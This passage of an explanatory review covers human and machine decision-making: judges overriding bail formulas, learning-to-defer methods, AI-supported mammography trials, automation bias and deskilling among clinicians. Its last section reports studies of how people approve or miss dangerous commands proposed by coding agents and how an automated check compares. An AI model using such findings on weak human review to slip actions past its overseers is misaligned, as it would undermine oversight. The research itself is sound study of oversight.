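The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, and all these results depend on the extrapolation. If we assume nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The result held under several other ways of estimating the missing outcomes, including one that extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and still gave at least 87%. The setting also made broken legs hard to notice, because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing,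 which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

The judges who beat the formula overrode it about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants, but they seem to have used other information better. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after dealing with another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, but the estimates for single judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify those who use discretion well and leave it only to them.

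A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of its cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without payment, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Randomisation avoids part of the selective labels problem. Both halves should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if the judge releases ten more of them without payment in one half, she must have demanded cash needlessly from ten fewer in that half.

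Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about six percentage points more often but did not make her decisions significantly more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, would also have done worse than the judge when given the same facts. The trial compared ways of deciding rather than individual judges, so it doesn't show what share of judges improved on the formula.

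These results conflict less with those of Angelova and colleagues than they appear to. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, in cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula would have recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it from 25%. Much of what was wrong with the formula may therefore have been a cut-off that was too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate constant, so they compared only how well judges and the formula ranked defendants by risk. A judge can improve on a harsh formula without predicting any better, but the county could also have made the formula less harsh by moving the cut-off.

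The final results from Dane County suggest that neither the formula nor the judge had much influence on what happened next. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the formula and 27% without it. They suspect that the formula predicted risk poorly there. They also estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave better if they had to pay bail.

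### Exceptions in hiring

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 hiring managers could follow or ignore the ratings. A manager made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, such as a yellow over a green. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

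The study measured how long new hires stayed, which mattered because half left within about 100 days and the first weeks were paid training. After a workplace began using the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, even though managers could ignore it. But their stays were 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in how often their manager made exceptions to the test.

For partial evidence on the missing outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers, but where the firms recorded hourly output, people hired by managers who made many exceptions produced no more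 than other hires.

The data show who was hired but not who received an offer, so hiring a yellow applicant looks like an exception even if every green one had turned the job down. Declined offers are a less likely explanation for the pattern because it held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. The analysis does not give the share of managers whose exceptions helped, and some managers may have had good reasons for theirs. The recruiters also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

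### Refusing a better forecast

People may overrule a formula because they dislike relying on one, rather than because they know something it leaves out. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people tolerated their own errors more readily than a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it forecast better than they did.

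In a later paper, the same team found a simple way to make people more willing to use a model. Participants predicted school students' percentile scores on a standardised test and could choose to use a model's forecasts. Fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70% did when they could adjust each one a little. A limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten. Participants' forecasts became more accurate because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved it. However, such small limits rule out the large corrections that justify overruling a formula. Somebody who can move a forecast of 90% by only two points cannot correct it for a broken leg.

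Judges also have to think about blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Such effects may not last. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found that risk scores reduced detention before trial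 by 8.5% in a Texas county, but only for about two months.

Whether people are averse to language models is less clear. In 2025, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 163 studies of attitudes to AI and found that people preferred AI to a human when they thought it was more capable and did not feel that the task called for treating them as individuals. In an experiment published that year by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, members of the public could not reliably tell a language model's medical answers from doctors', and they trusted the model's answers even when these were inaccurate. People may never stop trusting a fluent wrong answer, whereas they can see a statistical model's errors once the outcome is known.

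Professionals still make less use of automated advice than they could, as the Kenyan clinical officers and the doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did. The reason may not be aversion to machines. People also give too little weight to advice from other people, and a clinician with a full waiting room may not read the advice at all. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to present the same advice as coming from a colleague.

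### When the formula has the wrong aim

Sometimes a formula predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

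Discretion can correct such a fault, because a person may care about something the formula leaves out. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that when judges in Virginia received scores for the risk of reoffending, they kept giving young offenders lighter sentences despite their high scores. Those decisions were errors if treated as predictions, but courts have long considered youth a reason for leniency, and the score didn't account for that. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers reduced it to 9 points.

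Other evidence is less encouraging. Only about a third of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally than the formula would have. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the inaccurate ones weren't giving up accuracy for fairness. In Obermeyer's case, doctors had a say over some of the patients and undid a small part of the bias, far less than a program trained to predict illness would have. In 2017 the US immigration authorities changed their risk tool so that it never recommended release. Officers became only slightly more likely to overrule a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases they did order.

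If a formula has the wrong aim, every case is affected, and correcting it one override at a time makes the result depend on who is on duty. Changing the formula corrects all the cases at once, but somebody has to notice the fault and have the authority to fix it. Letting people overrule the formula can help an organisation notice, because a run of similar overrides suggests that the formula leaves something out. This is a reason to allow overrides even where they don't improve the average decision, and to require people to record which fact or value they relied on. A bank with such records could later check whether the borrowers with supermarket contracts had repaid and, if they had, add a line about contracts to the form.

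## Which cases should the machine decide alone, and which should go to a person?

People who may overrule a formula choose for themselves which cases to take out of its hands. Under deferral, a rule makes that choice beforehand, so the machine settles some cases alone and a person sees only the rest. A sensible rule compares expected costs. The machine should pass a case on when

machine's chance of error × cost of an error > person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

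Suppose a wrong decision on a loan costs the bank £2,000 on average, and an officer's review costs £60.

| Application | Program's chance of error | Officer's chance of error | Cost if program decides | Cost if officer decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with a steady salary | 2% | 4% | £40 | £140 | Program |
| Baker with a new supply contract | 30% | 15% | £600 | £360 | Officer |
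| Trader paid in several currencies | 35% | 45% | £700 | £960 | Program |

The program is most likely to be wrong about the trader, but it should keep the case because the officer would do worse. Following the rule costs £1,100 for the three loans. If the program instead sent the officer every case in which its chance of error exceeded 20%, the officer would decide both the baker's and the trader's loans. The total would then be £1,360, slightly more than the £1,340 it would cost to let the program decide all three.

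The officer's time also has to be worth paying for. Her review costs £60 and an error costs £2,000, so she should get a case only if she is at least three percentage points less likely than the machine to be wrong. Where errors cost more, as in medicine, a smaller advantage is enough.

### How a program learns when to defer

Programs that decline to answer uncertain cases date from the 1950s. The usual method gives the program a fixed penalty for each case it declines, which amounts to assuming that the person who takes over is equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the penalty with the person's actual errors and calls this approach learning to defer. In its example, a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

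One study tested programs that can defer cases to a decision-maker, using records of criminal defendants and patients and simulated decision-makers. One simulated decision-maker had information that the program lacked, but it was less accurate overall than the program and unreliable about younger defendants. The best programs deferred mainly on older defendants, and the program and decision-maker together did better than either alone. Programs trained with a fixed penalty for deferring did worse at every rate of deferral.

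In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. They train a network on past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known. For each case, training raises the network's output for the right answer and, if the expert was right, its output for asking the expert. The outputs must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. On a new case, the network gives the answer with the highest output, or passes the case to the expert if "ask the expert" has the highest output.

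Suppose that on some kind of case the network's best answer is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time. With enough data, the network's output for that answer settles at 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and its output for deferring settles at 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so it defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a sufficiently flexible network trained this way learns the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The training can also account for the expert's time by adding a penalty for it to the penalty for her errors, as *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does.

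A program that learns to answer and to defer at the same time can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. A simpler method trains the program alone, estimates separately how reliable the program and the expert are on each case, and follows the more reliable one. Joint training helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert, the joint method was right 70% of the time and the simpler one 62%. On a larger set of tweets that might contain hate speech, they differed by less than a percentage point.

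Dividing cases between a program and a person can also increase bias. The program wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. For a simulated moderator, the gap was 3 points. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points. An organisation therefore has to check the whole system for bias, because checking the program and the moderators separately can miss it.

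### When the estimates are wrong

Badly calibrated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases go to a person. If the program estimates a 2% chance of error on loans like the nurse's but the real chance is 20%, each one costs the bank an average of £400, when the officer could have decided it for £140. The officer never sees these loans, so she can't correct the mistake.

Calibration can also fail when a program moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from Britain's National Health Service. The system found more cancers than the first radiologist to read each scan. But when the team ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data differed enough from the earlier scans that its thresholds needed resetting.

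The person's skill changes too. If an experienced officer leaves and her replacement is wrong about loans like the baker's more than 27% of the time, the program should start deciding those loans itself. A rule trained on the old officer's decisions will keep sending them to the replacement. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of newer work on rules that allow for such changes.

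### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every scan, although few scans show cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI's assessment to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each scan. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

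The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Usual two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement would raise the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an effect of AI.

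According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial found that AI support increased the number of cancers detected at screening by 29% and reduced screen-reading work by 44%. If work means the number of readings, each scan averaged about 1.12 readings instead of 2, so roughly one scan in eight still went to two radiologists.

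The final figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The AI group had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the groups differed by chance, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these two outcomes.

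MASAI shows that a health service can safely save much of its radiologists' time by giving most scans one reader. It doesn't show how well the AI would do alone, because a radiologist still read every scan.

The German PRAIM study was larger but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. A "safety net" warned radiologists when they had judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

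The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, rather than having scans assigned at random. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. The correction matters a great deal, because before it the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The results held up under several other methods of correction, but they deserve less weight than a randomised trial's. Vara, which makes the software, also employs some of the researchers.

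PRAIM offers evidence on letting the machine decide alone. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read those scans, the programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

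The deferral rule makes explicit the choice between having radiologists read scans the AI tags as normal and using their time on other work. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these scans. With two readers per scan, that came to about 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers they found. A health service could probably save more lives by using that time elsewhere. But the 20 leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful, since those working without the AI software found cancer in such scans nearly twice as often (25 cancers in 107,164 scans, against 20 in 154,891). With so few cancers and no random assignment, that comparison is only suggestive.

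### Who should do the delegating?

In all these systems the machine or its designer decides which cases the person sees, but the person could instead decide which cases to hand to the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared the two approaches using 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals, each with ten possible labels.

| Arrangement | Pictures labelled correctly |
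|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who may delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that may delegate to people | 87% |

The AI passed a picture to a person when its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This rule came close to the 89.9% accuracy that a perfect allocation would have achieved. It worked because the AI's confidence was well calibrated (it implied 76.9% accuracy, and the AI achieved 77%) and because people could often label the pictures that the AI could not.

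A second experiment, with 453 people, suggests that algorithm aversion doesn't explain why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4, and they mostly delegated the pictures they felt unsure about. When the researchers advised them to delegate everything below a 4, they delegated 34% of pictures instead of 13%, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%. Enforcing the rule automatically did no better than using the AI alone.

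People didn't know which pictures they were getting wrong. Their certainty rose with their accuracy on easier pictures, but the two were unrelated on pictures that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly. Someone who has never learned to tell two similar breeds of dog apart may have no reason to feel unsure. Even on pictures where people were fully certain, they were wrong 13% of the time, and the AI was probably also more accurate on those pictures than it was on average.

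Telling people the right answer and the AI's answer after every picture made no detectable difference, which is discouraging because feedback is the obvious way to teach people their limits. With blurred pictures, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but having the AI delegate to people whenever its confidence was below 50% would still have produced 63% accuracy. The participants were online workers doing a task that needs no training. Professionals may know their limits better, though Fügener and colleagues cite research suggesting that training improves this self-knowledge very little.

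### Choosing the division from two measurements

A designer can also combine deferral with advice by showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they receive. There are too many combinations to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to choose among them by measuring how often the AI gives each probability, after calibration, and how often people are right when shown that probability.

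In their experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a probability from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the screen.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The AI should decide alone where it is more accurate than people, which here means when the probability it gives a statement is below 33% or above 69%. People should judge the statements in between. If people's measured accuracy curves upward towards both ends of the probability scale, as it did here, exact probabilities help them more than vague ones.

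The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. To test this, the team used the measurements to predict how five arrangements would perform, then tried them on about 2,000 other people:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
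| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%, so deferral produced synergy but advice without deferral did not. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The largest miss was for people working alone, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

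As in the picture experiments, people overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Radiologists showed the opposite pattern in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier work, giving too little weight to the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

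The same measurements can be used to estimate the effect of a better AI without another experiment. Working alone with web search, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, would be right 86.4% of the time. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but this would add less than half a percentage point to accuracy. Letting people decide everything after seeing Sol's probability would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The team checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so some of the remaining cases may have no clear answer.

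### What is left for the person

Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87% by pairing the AI with people who had labelled all 100 pictures, easy and hard. If the AI actually deferred to people, they would see only the hard ones. The researchers think this could make the work more interesting, because the machine would handle the routine cases, but they acknowledge that people would lose control over what they work on.

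Hard cases also take longer. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 67 seconds on scans without the normal tag and 39 seconds on scans with it. Removing the 59% of scans in the AI group that the AI tagged normal would therefore save only about 46% of the reading time. People will also appear less accurate if they see only the hard cases. The fact-checkers were right about 69% of the time on all statements, but only about 64% of the time on those that the AI would hand over to them. A manager who compared these figures with the AI's accuracy on its easy cases could wrongly conclude that people were no longer needed.

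People may actually get worse too, because they have fewer cases to practise on and newcomers have no easy ones to start with. If the rule is then updated to reflect their higher error rate, it will pass them even fewer cases.

Sending people a random sample of the cases the machine would normally decide alone could slow this down. It would also let an organisation check the machine's calibration and measure people's skill on ordinary work. Having an officer decide a loan like the nurse's costs the bank an extra £100 on average, so sending one in fifty to an officer would add £2 to the average cost of such loans.

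## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A person can correct a machine's mistake only after noticing it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why noticing mistakes gets harder as automation improves. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer handles normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

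Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies. Handling these takes skills that fade without practice. A practised operator can bring a plant to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who has spent years watching a screen will overshoot, and then can't tell whether the plant or their own correction is at fault. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automatic plants had once run them manually, but their successors would not have that experience.

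Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer uses more factors in its decisions than a person can consider, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

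### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and so repeat its errors. In a summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer refuses the baker because the program wrongly rates her a bad risk. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a forged payslip.

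Psychologists began using flight simulators in the 1990s to study whether people notice an automated aid's mistakes. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots an engine fire warning that the other instruments contradicted. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. In a 1999 experiment, students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events on their instruments. Students with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to report them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed such errors to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are busy.

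Radiologists make the same errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide the patient's next steps. Each scan came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
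|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, though only five radiologists were in the most experienced group. The two columns compare different mammograms rather than the same ones read with and without AI, so they don't show exactly how much of the fall the suggestions caused.

In a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at these scans only slightly less when using the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Some readers may therefore have seen the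 suspicious area and taken the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless. When the AI wrongly marked healthy scans, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% unaided, possibly because the marks gave them something to check.

Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received the original advice, a difference of 14 points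 after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

In these experiments the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be, so the results show how people cope with errors, not how much harm automation bias does overall. When the only errors are ones the model makes naturally, its advice may still help on balance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right ones to wrong. Advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on judging tissue samples, AI advice moved experts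 across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38.

### When errors are rare

When a machine is reliable, its reviewer has few errors to find. Suppose a bank's program makes one error in every 200 decisions. An officer reviews every decision, catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions there are 50 errors, of which she catches 35. She also flags about 498 of the 9,950 correct decisions, so only about one in 15 of her flags marks a real error.

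The problem grows as the program improves, even if her skill stays the same:

| Program's errors | Flags that are real errors | Decisions she reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 2 in 5 | 29 |
| 1 in 200 | about 1 in 15 | 286 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 144 | 2,857 |

If she reviews 40 decisions a day, she catches an error about every seven working days in the middle row and every 14 weeks in the last. If the bank reversed every decision she flagged, it would fix 35 errors and create 498. It therefore needs a second check on her flags, and the people who do it will soon learn that most of her flags are wrong. For at least half of them to be right, she would have to flag no more than about 0.35% of the correct decisions.

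She will probably respond by flagging less, which is reasonable, but she will miss more errors. Her attention may also suffer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Her experience with the program also encourages her to trust it, since an officer who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time.

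### What the remedies achieve

Explaining a machine's reasoning may not help people notice its mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than seeing only the AI's confidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

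Chanda and colleagues also found that physicians were more likely to accept a model's answer when they thought a cited source supported it, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, and in 23 of 25 if none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it.

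According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. If a program refuses a baker a loan because of a missed payment in March, the loan officer can check the March statement. If the stated reason is a weak risk profile, she has nothing to check.

Some direct evidence supports displaying the machine's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a confidence score and traffic-light colour for each answer. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Each confidence score was the average of ratings by three other language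 models, so the method needs extra computing. It would also fail on mistakes that all the models share, where a green light could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance in some experiments. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people most disliked the designs that reduced it most. But the dermatology physicians all recorded their own answers first, and still gave up about a third of the correct ones when the model was wrong. The clinicians who worked with a customised GPT did no better when they gave their opinion first. Deciding first does leave a record of what the person would have done alone, so an organisation can count how many errors the advice corrects and how many it introduces.

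Planting errors could give the reviewer more to find. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. If the bank added four false decisions to every 200 real ones, the officer would catch an error every 58 decisions or so, and about one flag in four would be right. The bank would also learn how many errors she misses, and her workload would rise by only 2%. But the bank must make sure that no planted decision reaches a customer, and she may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real ones. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling the officer that each planted error was a test, after she has reviewed it, might avoid this.

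When errors are rare, slower review takes many hours for each extra error caught. Suppose an extra minute per decision raises the officer's catch rate from 70% to 80%. She then catches one more error in every 2,000 decisions, which takes 33 extra hours. The extra time may not help even that much. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned right answers for wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, though their errors were larger under pressure. It also matters whether accepting or correcting the advice takes longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason for changing the advice but not for accepting it could therefore make automation bias worse.

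### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could recognise an error if she looked properly. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that doctors may lose some of this ability after AI is introduced. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

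This fits Bainbridge's prediction, but the study was observational and involved only 19 doctors, all experienced. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found unaided in the first, which suggests that something other than their skill may have changed. The patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have been searching less carefully. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it.

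Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither can fully prepare them for a fault nobody has foreseen.

### Approving an agent's actions

Programming agents often ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file, so records of these requests show how people review a mostly reliable machine. Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it changed one of the requests each tester saw into a clearly dangerous command.

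Only 13.6% of the testers refused the harmful command they were asked to approve. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own check. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful. A full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that the testers and the check each blocked.

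People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Frequent interruptions therefore show that users are steering the work, but not that they are catching dangerous actions.

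Programmers' own accounts are more favourable than the experiment's results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. It found that 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges.

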